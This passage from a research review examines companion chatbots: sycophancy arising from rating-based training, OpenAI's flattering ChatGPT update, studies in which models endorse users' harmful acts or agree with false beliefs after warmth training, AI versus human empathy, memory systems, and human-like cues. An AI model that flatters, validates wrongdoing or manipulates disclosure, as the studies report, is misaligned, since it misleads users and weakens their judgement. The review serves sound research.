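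An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores the frank reply to the brother 0.3 higher than the validating one, while the thumbs signal scores the validating reply 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has 0.4 times the weight of the main one, the frank reply still leads by 0.1. At 0.8 times, the validating reply leads by 0.1. With β at 0.1, that change raises the share of validating replies from 27% to 73%, even though nobody decided that the chatbot should flatter people. Clicks may also be more biased than paid ratings, because the person clicking is usually the person the reply is about.

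OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction, a decision it later called "the wrong call". A trial that measures whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting whether it pleases them too much.

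OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and did not publish figures showing how much each change contributed. It also suspected that the chatbot's memory of users made the problem worse in some cases. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch. However, when the company later made ChatGPT less effusive, users complained that it sounded like a robot, and the company made it friendlier again, according to the magazine Nautilus.

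### How often models take the user's side

Much early research tested whether a model would agree with a false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models endorse what a user has done, which they call social sycophancy. This is closer to what people discuss with a companion. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model replies that she did what was right for her, the reply both contradicts and flatters her.

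The team tested 11 models on three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. The human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models cleared the writer 51% of the time. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

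Cheng and colleagues summarise this as models affirming users 49% more often than people did. The figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts is zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On the advice requests, the gap seems to be 48 points, which would put the models at about 87%.

The rates for the first and third sets count only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action. For the advice requests, that was a median of 885 out of 3,027 replies per model, so the rates leave out the many replies that took no clear side. In the Reddit set, readers had blamed every writer, so a model choosing at random would clear about half of them. The 51% shows that the models often disagreed with the readers, but only the comparison on general advice clearly shows that they tend to side with the user.

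The tests ran between March and August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, all of which have newer successors. None of the 11 models tested was a companion app.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

The same team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

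| Set-up | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a human or AI label | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who received agreement with people who received disapproval. Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour. In the live chats, the effects were about one point on a seven-point scale for people's belief that they were right and half a point for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. This may be because the agreeable replies mentioned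 the other person less often.

Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back. Some called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

The size of the harm is uncertain because the experiments had no neutral condition. The disapproving chatbot may account for part of the difference by making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took neutral replies as approval, but a group that talked to no chatbot would have provided a baseline. The experiments also mostly measured people's intentions right after a single exchange. Someone who describes the same quarrel to a companion every evening for a month might become even less willing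 to apologise, or might grow tired of being told they are right.

### Training a model to sound warm

Models can also learn to agree excessively without being trained on people's choices between replies. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) produced this effect by training five models, from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, to imitate warm replies. They created the training data by taking real conversations between people and chatbots and rewriting each of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same.

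The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average on plain questions was 7.4. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and then agrees.

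Retraining can damage a model in other ways, so the team checked for this. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which did worse on one test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. These results make the warm style the most likely cause of the warm models' extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth in human writing tends to go with avoiding contradiction, so a model that learns one also learns the other.

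Their definition of warmth complicates this explanation because it included validating language as well as empathy and an informal tone. The models may therefore have learned to validate people directly, which would make the experiment weaker evidence about friendliness itself. The results from Cheng's group fit that reading. When they changed only a reply's tone and kept its verdict the same, the friendlier version had no greater effect on people's judgement of the dispute. A warm tone seems to cause most of its harm when it changes what the model says.

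Companion apps often create a warm character through written instructions, without retraining the model. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) tested this approach on two models. The instructions reduced reliability less, and less consistently, than retraining did, but errors still rose by as much as 12 points in one model and 14 in the other when users stated false beliefs.

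### The parts of an empathic reply

Suppose someone tells a companion chatbot that a company rejected her by email after three interviews. A typical reply might be, "You must be so disappointed. Anyone would be, after all that work. I'm really sorry. Did they give you a reason?"

The first sentence names a feeling that she did not mention, which makes the chatbot seem to have understood more than she literally said. The second validates the feeling by treating it as a normal reaction, and the third expresses care. The final question shows interest and invites her to say more about herself, which the brain-scanning work on self-disclosure suggests people find rewarding in itself.

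Validating a feeling is different from approving an action. In the wedding example, the frank reply to the brother acknowledged that the seating plan must have hurt and still questioned his decision to stay away. A chatbot can therefore be empathic without being sycophantic. But if a rater simply picks the more pleasant reply, the reward model's training data does not record whether the reply was more pleasant because it validated the feeling or because it approved the action.

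### Blind ratings, labels and feeling heard

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. In the third experiment, the human writers were volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Participants judged the AI's reply better 74% of the time when they did not know the source, and 62% of the time when the replies were accurately labelled. The AI's lead in rated compassion was also smaller with labels, falling from 0.83 to 0.38 points on a five-point scale.

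In the fourth experiment, raters scored the replies separately for understanding, validation and care. The AI scored higher on all three, with the widest gap on care. Its advantage was also larger for bad experiences than for good ones. This is a fair test of written replies but a limited test of human empathy, because the volunteers normally work by telephone, only five of them took part, and the raters had not lived through the events.

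Results are less favourable to AI when the recipients themselves judge the replies. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, people described a difficult situation of their own and received a reply. AI replies made them feel more heard than human replies did, but a reply had less effect if they believed it came from an AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary, AI and human replies did equally well when accurately labelled.

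The largest set of experiments isolates the effect of telling people that a human wrote a reply. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-generated reply, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. These participants found the reply more empathic and supportive, and it left them with more positive feelings. The result held for short and long replies, different delays and different language models. Even in this group, those who suspected that the writer had used AI felt less empathy in the reply.

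In the first of the nine studies, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations. This means that a random participant from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the AI-label group about 60% of the time. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.* (Zhao, 2025) repeated that study as a Stanford class project with a newer model and 272 participants, and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. On average, both of Zhao's groups still found the replies empathetic, even though the AI label lowered the ratings.

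The label matters more for some kinds of empathy than for others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a study in which replies emphasised understanding, shared feeling or concern. Replies that focused on understanding scored almost the same whether they were labelled as AI or human. Those that claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them scored higher when people thought a human had written them. So an AI label does most harm when a companion chatbot says that it feels something or cares, even though Ovsyannikova's participants thought care was what the AI expressed best.

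In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose, for each scenario, whether a person or ChatGPT would reply to them. The replies were always truthfully labelled. In the first three studies, participants chose the person 57%, 58% and 62% of the time. But when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as more empathic than the person's and felt more heard.

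That second finding depends heavily on who writes the human replies. In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote them, and the AI led by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. In the third, the replies came from crisis-line volunteers and other people judges had picked for their empathy, and the lead shrank to about 0.2 points. Participants also rated the AI only when they had chosen it, which probably favoured it somewhat.

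Rubin's group found a much stronger preference for people in an experiment where participants chose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Forty per cent were willing to wait up to two years for the human reply, according to Nautilus. When asked about such a long wait, people may be stating a principle more than predicting what they would do. Some participants also chose to wait just to have a person read what they had written, even without a reply.

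### What empathy is for

Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and one of Rubin's co-authors, offered an explanation in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote its two main points. The first is that once people know an AI wrote the words, they can no longer feel that anyone shares their pain or joy. The second is that human empathy is valuable because it takes limited time and effort, so people who give it show that the recipient matters to them. An AI's empathy doesn't use up limited time or effort, and it does not single anyone out.

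*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. Suppose you think a new friend is equally likely to value you or not. A friend who values you would reply thoughtfully to bad news 90% of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 30% of the time. A thoughtful reply then raises the chance that the friend values you from 50% to 75%. If a chatbot replies thoughtfully to everyone, its reply isn't evidence that it values you, however good the reply is.

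The opposing view focuses on how support affects the person who receives it, and treats whether the AI feels anything as mostly unimportant. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom, argues that expressions of empathy can leave people feeling validated and understood, and that more people feeling this way could increase human flourishing. Inzlicht and Cameron also worked on the studies in which people rated AI replies highly, so both sides have run experiments, and they disagree more about what empathy is for than about the results.

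Perry's account explains why the AI label does most harm to expressions of care and shared feeling, and why some people would wait for a human who will read their message but never answer. Her point about effort is harder to reconcile with Wenger and colleagues' finding that participants thought the AI's replies took more effort than the human ones, even though they knew which were which. People may judge effort by the detail in a reply and forget what they know about its source.

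The opposing view is most convincing about comfort. If a kind message makes someone feel less alone with bad news, the relief is real even if a machine wrote the message. Whether the relief lasts is a question for the longer trials on loneliness. Advice is different because people can feel supported by bad advice. Participants in Cheng's experiments preferred the replies that made them less willing to mend a relationship.

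Tagesson and Stenseke also challenge Perry, arguing that the value of empathy cannot depend only on the recipient's attitude, since a parent's care is valuable even to a child who doubts it. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses AI empathy merely because people dislike the AI label, but it is equally a problem for anyone who thinks that feeling supported is enough.

They also point out that the AI in these disputes responds the same way to everyone, whereas people empathise selectively. They think a fairer test would use a system tuned to one person, which treated that person as more important than anyone else and showed more empathy as the relationship deepened. Participants in these experiments mostly read isolated replies from a source they had no history with. A regular user of a companion chatbot receives replies that draw on what the app has stored about them, and has some reason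 to expect the same warmth tomorrow, at least while the company keeps the product as it is.

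## Personalisation: memory, customisation and mirroring

Memory, customisation and mirroring, in which the chatbot imitates the user's manner, each resemble a kind of recognition that people get from one another. Someone who remembers your news seems to care about you, someone with traits you like seems right for you, and someone who talks like you seems to think like you.

### From a message on Tuesday to a question on Saturday

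Chatting with a language model does not normally change it, so a companion app has to store information about the user outside the model. The steps below come from research systems, and a particular app may work differently.

Suppose a user writes on Tuesday 9 June 2026, "My sister's exam is on Friday and she's barely sleeping." A language model extracts the facts worth keeping from the conversation. The instructions in *Memory-R2* (2026) ask for preferences, relationships, family structure and plans, among other things. "Friday" will be ambiguous in a month, so the software also has to work out the date. *ContextFact* (2026) supplies the date and weekday of the conversation for this purpose, and the system in *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) extracts absolute dates and the people mentioned. The note might read, "The user's sister has an exam on Friday 12 June 2026 and is sleeping badly."

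The software then converts the note into an embedding, a long list of numbers that act as coordinates, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. *ENGRAM* (2025) stores each note with its embedding in an ordinary database. Some systems also revise their notes. The system in *Thinking Ahead* (2026) updates old facts when new information arrives and, after every 50 new facts, merges similar ones from the same week.

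On Saturday the user writes, "My sister's finally asleep. What a week." The software makes an embedding of this message too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. Similarity of meaning can miss exact names and dates, so *MemRouter* (2026) adds a score for shared keywords, then makes small adjustments for speaker and time. Without those adjustments, the formula is:

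score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × keyword match

With invented values, three stored notes might score like this:

| Stored note | Similarity | Keyword match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister has an exam on Friday 12 June and is sleeping badly | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| User works night shifts | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| User prefers oat milk | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |

The software inserts the top notes into the prompt. If the prompt also includes today's date, the model can work out that the exam was yesterday, and "How did her exam go?" becomes a likely reply.

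If the user had only written "Morning!", this search would probably have missed the exam, because a greeting has little in common with the note. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice agent that avoids this problem by generating an opening line before each session from the history of the previous one. A companion built this way could ask about the exam before the user mentioned her sister, which would probably feel more like someone had been thinking about her.

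### Forgotten, mistaken and badly timed memories

Any of these steps can go wrong. The extraction instructions in *PSD* (2026) allow at most five facts from each segment of conversation, so the exam might never be saved to the database if the chat contains many other facts. The search can also rank the wrong note first, or find one that stopped being true weeks ago.

Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight users of AI companions and similar chatbots about times when the AI had remembered or forgotten something. One user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked, "are you okay?", because the user had been low two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things. One companion invented a romantic backstory for a user's character, and another treated someone who was sometimes outgoing as an introvert in every situation.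 The interviewees preferred the AI to use its memory to pick up where things had left off, for example by asking whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common these failures are, but they reveal a weakness in searching by similarity, which finds memories on the same topic whether or not the user wants to be reminded of them. In one of the team's test scenarios, a user who had been anxious about an exam for two weeks felt it had gone well and wanted to celebrate. A DeepSeek model brought up the sleeplessness and the worries about "possibly failing" again by suggesting that the user put them aside.

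Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that make the model check, for example, whether a fact is still true and whether there is a reason to mention it now. They tested these instructions on 80 scenarios with five models. Two AI judges preferred the replies written with the instructions to those written without them, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. Some of that preference came from general conversational advice included in the instructions. In a smaller test with two models, where both versions included this advice, the margins were only about 6 and 8 points. Nobody has yet asked users which replies they prefer.

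Some companies charge for memory. When Rauh and colleagues tried to read the memories Paradot had stored, the app showed them an upgrade offer. This makes mistakes harder to fix, since users cannot correct notes they cannot see. Some apps advertise "infinite" memory, but even an app that had it could fit only a selection of its memories into each prompt. *MemRouter*, for instance, retrieves 60 items.

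### Making a character

Customisation starts at sign-up in some apps. Rauh and colleagues report that Replika begins with a long survey about what the user wants and about their mental health. Depending on the app, users can set a character's name, body, age, gender, voice and backstory, and write its "thoughts". HiWaifu and Linky offer less customisation and focus more on ready-made characters. Appearance options can cost extra, and in Paradot the white skin tones cost more than any others.

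Making a character may create attachment because people tend to value things more when they have put work into them, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. In a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues, people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving of its mistakes. Someone who has spent an evening writing a companion's childhood may likewise excuse its bad replies, and would lose that work by switching to another app.

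Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 169 people in the United States and Britain why they had customised an AI. Most used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, and only 5% used Character.AI. Participants could give several reasons. The most common was practical help, at 83%, while 40% wanted emotional support or companionship.

About 70% of participants changed their settings again after the set-up. Forty-one per cent involved the AI in the customisation, some to get better wording and others because they saw it as a partner. "This is a relationship, not a dictator ship," one wrote. Another compared seeing the result to watching one's children do well at school. Some participants said customising the AI made them feel closer or more attached to it.

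Others used the same settings to keep their distance from the AI. One participant made it colder to feel "a bit more in control", and 19% of the sample wanted it to challenge them more. Customisation can therefore reduce the flattery that training tends to produce, although one participant found that the model kept agreeing with everything despite instructions to stop. Skjuve and colleagues use the term "pseudo-autonomy" for a feeling of control over a system whose limits the company still sets.

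The study cannot show that customisation caused the attachment. It had no comparison group, and people who already felt close to a chatbot may have been more willing to spend time on its personality. Testing the effect requires an experiment in which researchers assign some people to customise a chatbot and others to use one without customising it.

### An avatar of one's own

In an experiment reported in *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 US adults each chatted with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. One group saw no avatar, one chose from seven ready-made animals, and one described an animal, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", for an image generator to draw.

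The groups differed in rapport, a score based on feelings of connection, comfort, care and respect. Avatar type explained about 4% of the variation (ω² = 0.040, p = 0.013). People who created an avatar averaged 3.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.53 for those who picked one, a gap of about half a standard deviation. But neither group differed significantly from the people who had no avatar.

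Brandt and Wang conclude that creative control builds rapport, but the results could equally mean that picking from a gallery weakens it. People who had picked an avatar talked more about the AI system itself, and such conversations tended to have lower rapport, though the link with rapport was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The avatar also made no significant difference to the other six outcomes, including trust and engagement.

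### Imitating the user

The same experiment tested automatic imitation of the user's writing style. For half the participants, the chatbot used one friendly, moderately formal style throughout. For the other half, software analysed pronouns, articles and other small words in the user's last five messages and turned the pattern into an instruction for the next reply, such as to be casual and social. The participants did not know about this. They liked the fixed style better. The researchers had expected imitation to help because similar use of these words between people is associated with greater rapport.

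In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026) imitated personality instead, with more success. In each of three experiments, participants talked to two versions of a GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 chatbot, knowing that both were AI. They then rated how similar, close and understood they felt, and whether they had enjoyed the chat and would chat again.

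The table gives the main results of all four experiments. Cohen's d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and ρ is a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

| Experiment | People analysed | Versions compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Wang | 162 | Imitated style or fixed style | Fixed style more satisfying (d = 0.35) |
| Castiello and colleagues, 1 | 89 | Anxious or calm | More anxious people felt closer to the anxious version (ρ = 0.30) |
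| Castiello and colleagues, 2 | 97 | Extroverted or introverted | More extroverted people felt closer to the extroverted version (ρ = 0.28) |
| Castiello and colleagues, 3 | 100 | User's own personality or its opposite | Own personality preferred (d = 0.57) |

People may like a chatbot to resemble them as long as its manner stays the same, which would reconcile the results. Castiello's chatbots each had one personality throughout a conversation, while Brandt and Wang's imitating chatbot could change its manner from one reply to the next. Brandt and Wang favour this explanation and suggest that the changes made the character seem incoherent. Their participants even rated the fixed style as more adaptive than the imitating one (d = 0.48).

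But the imitation barely worked. On average, the two chatbots matched their users' style equally well, and the imitating one only kept its match steadier as the conversation went on. The experiment is therefore better evidence about one unsuccessful method of imitation than about the effects of a chatbot that does sound like its user. None of its results on the seven main outcomes would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

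The personality experiments have a different problem, which is that almost anyone might prefer a pleasant chatbot, whether or not it resembles them. In the third experiment, the version with the user's own personality sent far more positive messages than its opposite (d = 1.0) and fewer negative ones. For an agreeable, calm user, the opposite version would be disagreeable and anxious. Agreeable and extroverted participants showed the strongest preference for their own personality, as a general preference for pleasant chatbots would predict. In the first experiment, participants overall preferred the calm chatbot (d = 0.62), and in the second, introverts felt no closer to the introverted version than extroverts did.

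The ratings also favour similarity, because two of the six questions asked participants how similar to or different from the chatbot they felt. A fairer test would add a third chatbot, equally pleasant to everyone, to see whether people still preferred the one that resembled them.

### What the user has to reveal

A chatbot can ask how the exam went only if the user has mentioned it. Better recognition usually requires more personal data, and the instructions for extracting memories target facts that people might hesitate to give a company, such as their relationships and plans. The chatbot also stores data about people who never used the app, such as the sister in the example, who did not agree to have details about her sleep kept in a database.

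Users interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reported sharing more as they grew more comfortable with their companions. One described ChatGPT as "the very intelligent box that I put information into", in contrast to a companion that seemed to have an identity. Some were careful about what they said or deleted conversations to control what the chatbot knew.

Sumida and colleagues followed 24 students through ten daily voice conversations of about five minutes each. When students felt better remembered in one session, they tended to be more comfortable disclosing personal matters in the next. But everyone used the same memory system, so the study compared students' impressions of being remembered, not agents with and without memory. The score for those impressions averaged two questions, one of which was whether the agent "understands me". A student who was already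 growing to like the agent might therefore have scored higher on both memory and disclosure. Earlier familiarity and enjoyment did predict the memory score.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the effect of memory. They randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and analysed the 992 who completed five daily conversations about their relationships with other people. One chatbot had no personal information, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long survey. The number of personal disclosures rose over the five days in every group, but faster with memory. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without personal information, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.052).

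The faster rise came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The memory group did not rate their conversations as more intimate than other participants did, so if the result holds up, people may reveal more to a chatbot that remembers them without realising they are doing so.

The apps' privacy policies give users little idea of what happens to these disclosures. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi claimed the right to use data for "any purpose", and that HiWaifu's terms were ambiguous about whether messages could be shared with third parties. Replika shows users a diary written in the character's voice, and some entries seem designed to draw out more personal information.

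Deleting a conversation may not delete the notes the software made from it. Some research systems label each note with its source, which would let an app remove both together. The interviewees in Guo and colleagues' study also wanted to see and correct their stored memories, and one wanted the companion to ask before using them. But asking permission to mention a particular memory, such as a sister's exam, already brings it up.

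### Whether personalisation causes attachment

Design advice often treats personalisation as a source of attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, warns designers that a chatbot's memory of personal details and shared history can deepen emotional bonds. The paper recommends that designers let users control this memory and avoid using it to create dependency.

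The strongest test so far, a trial by Akbulut and colleagues, did not find that personalisation made people feel closer to a chatbot. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as much better tailored to them (d = 0.67 with memory and 0.79 with the survey profile), but average closeness was 4.16 without personal information, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile. Closeness rose from day to day at about the same rate in all three groups, so repeated conversation may have produced the closeness that people usually credit to memory. A month-long trial by Hannah Kirk and colleagues also found mostly null effects of memory.

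The five-day trial might have missed a small effect, because the team designed it to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations. Participants were also paid to discuss assigned topics, and by the last day the chatbot had only four earlier conversations to draw on. A companion that can still recall, two years later, the week a user's father died might have an effect that a five-day trial could not detect.

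The claim that personalisation causes lasting attachment is still an assumption. The experiments on avatars and mirroring show that design can change how people feel about a chatbot straight after a short chat, but they included no later follow-up. Users' accounts make it plausible that creating a character deepens the bond for some people. Researchers could test the claim by letting half of a group of new users design their companions, giving each of the others a companion designed by someone else, and comparing how the two groups react when they have to give up their companions months later.

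## Apparent agency: signs of feelings, a will and a life of one's own

A companion chatbot that asks how the user's sister did in her exam appears to have been paying attention. If it adds that it was nervous all morning and wrote about her in its diary, it also appears to have feelings and a life that goes on while the user is away.

In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) describe two capacities that people look for in a mind. Agency, in the narrow sense, is the capacity to plan and act, and experience is the capacity to feel things such as pain or fear. People usually attribute some agency to machines but very little experience. The apparent agency of a companion chatbot includes both capacities, although most experiments measure only one.

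### Where the cues come from

Developers add some human-like cues on purpose, such as a name, a voice or a "typing" icon. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that others are by-products. Models learn from human-written text full of first-hand accounts of feelings and experiences, and when they imitate it, they sometimes produce such accounts themselves. Persona instructions are another source.

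| Cue | Example | Likely main source |
|---|---|---|
| First-person feelings | A character pines for the user soon after they meet | Training, strengthened by persona instructions |
| Preferences | A Paradot profile lists what the character likes | Persona instructions, displayed by the interface |
| A past | A Paradot character has a job and a home city | Persona instructions, with details invented by the model |
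| Self-disclosure | A chatbot describes how it copes with nerves at parties | Training |
| Disagreement | A user asks for an AI that challenges them | Persona instructions, often against the pull of training |
| Jealousy | Linky has a category of possessive, obsessive characters | Persona instructions |
| Activity while the user is away | Replika's character keeps a diary | Interface, with text probably written by a model |

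The last column is partly inference because companies rarely publish their persona instructions and because even the auditors of the five apps could not always separate the interface from the model.

In Paradot, the interface and the model both contribute to a character's apparent life. The interface displays the character's job and city in a profile, much as a dating app would. The app presumably gives the model the same details so that the character stays consistent in conversation. The model can then invent details that nobody at the company wrote, such as a rude colleague or a slow commute.

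Replika's diary depends more on presentation. Rauh and colleagues found entries about what the character "did" and "thought" while "living in their world" during the user's absence. These sentences would look like small talk in a chat, but on a screen called a diary they look like a record of events that took place before the user opened the app.

### Measuring human-like behaviour over several turns

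In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured 14 human-like behaviours in four general models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four date from 2024 and have successors. Another language model played the user. It opened each five-turn conversation with one of 960 messages, such as a complaint about burnout followed by a question about what the chatbot enjoyed as a child. Three models then judged the replies, and for most behaviours the team counted an instance when at least two of the three judges found it.

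The four models behaved similarly. Only validation and first-person pronouns appeared in more than half of the messages from every model. Human-like behaviours were most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. The team suspects that developers train models to be friendly but to avoid referring to a family or a childhood. If so, a companion app that gives its character a home city restores a cue that the makers of general assistants try to remove.

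For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. A single-message test would therefore miss many of them, but the late appearances do not show that chatbots become more human-like as a conversation goes on. A behaviour with a constant 10% chance of appearing in each reply would turn up in about 41% of five-turn conversations, and in roughly three-quarters of those it would first appear after the opening reply. One human-like reply also made another more likely in the next turn, especially for claims about inner states or a body. This is better evidence of a build-up, but it may partly reflect opening questions that invited such claims throughout the conversation.

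The team also had 1,101 people talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. One version had instructions to show many human-like behaviours and the other to show few. People rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. A random participant from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 71% of the time. Both groups used the same model, so written instructions alone can change how human it seems.

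### Names, emotions and faces

A name and a picture can change how people treat a chatbot, but expressed emotion seems to matter more. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 244 people labelled images with a chatbot they knew was an AI. It labelled 12 images correctly and the last eight incorrectly. Then it apologised and blamed poor cooling, dust and long working hours.

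In one experiment, some participants met "Jamie", a chatbot with a human silhouette as its profile picture, and others met "AI-Bot-002", which had a robot. The chatbot either expressed sadness and self-blame or stated the facts, with or without emojis. Participants' sympathy averaged 4.77 on a seven-point scale with the emotional chatbot and 3.26 with the factual one. The chatbot's identity made a smaller difference, with averages of 4.34 for Jamie and 3.71 for AI-Bot-002. Participants also rated the emotional chatbot higher than the factual one on having a mind of its own, intentions and free will (4.14 against 2.70).

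Participants gave more comfort to the more human-like chatbots, though not very much. Coders scored the comfort in participants' messages from 1 to 9. The typical score was about 4.4 when the chatbot had all three human-like features and 1.7 when it had none. These figures are the team's logarithmic averages converted back to the original scale. A score of 4 means something like telling the chatbot not to worry. Part of the difference may be ordinary manners, since a chatbot that only lists technical faults gives people little reason to comfort it.

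Even so, the result fits an argument in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). It proposes that companions appeal both to people's need for comfort and to their motivation to look after others, while most other objects of attachment don't do both. A user may therefore stay partly out of a sense of responsibility. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that designers avoid implying that the AI has needs the user must satisfy, and that the AI never express jealousy or neediness when someone disengages.

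A chatbot that expresses feelings does not always make people feel closer to it. Jang and colleagues had 193 Korean students complete a scripted session with an AI counsellor, which appeared as either a faceless robot or a photograph of a woman. It discussed problems such as academic stress in one of three ways: as plain fact, as a painful experience someone else had told it about, or as a painful experience of its own. The table shows how close students felt to the counsellor on a seven-point scale.

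| Appearance | Plain fact | Someone else's experience | Its own experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3.25 | 4.21 | 3.45 |
| Photograph of a woman | 2.90 | 3.35 | 4.11 |

The team argues that deep feelings clash with what people expect of a machine, so a robot that claims them loses the closeness it would gain from lighter disclosure. A simpler explanation is that students may have disliked the robot's last version because it was implausible rather than too emotional, whereas a counselling program really could have heard about someone else's experience.

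The robot's peak is also less secure than it looks, because it depends on the 31 people left after the researchers removed 21 participants from that condition alone. They had reason to remove them, since an unusual number of responses had arrived in a short period and differed from the rest of the sample. The photograph did not make the counsellor seem more human, since students rated the robot as more human-like overall. Every version had a picture, so the experiment cannot show how people would react to the same disclosures in a plain text chat.

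Text alone created some closeness in two experiments reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026). For about 15 minutes, 492 university students exchanged answers to a series of questions with a partner. The researchers had collected the partner's answers beforehand, either from real people or from PaLM 2, an older Google model playing fictional students. When the questions were personal and participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI characters than to the real people (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-point scale).

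The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships than people's answers did, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words (r = 0.24). That makes self-disclosure a plausible cause of the closeness. But there were only 12 sets of personal answers, six from people and six from the AI, and they may have differed in other ways that affected how close participants felt.

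### Whether approval means more from someone who could refuse it

Praise from a person seems valuable partly because the person could have withheld it. If so, apparent agency should make a chatbot's approval more rewarding, because a companion that seems to have moods and opinions also seems able to disapprove.

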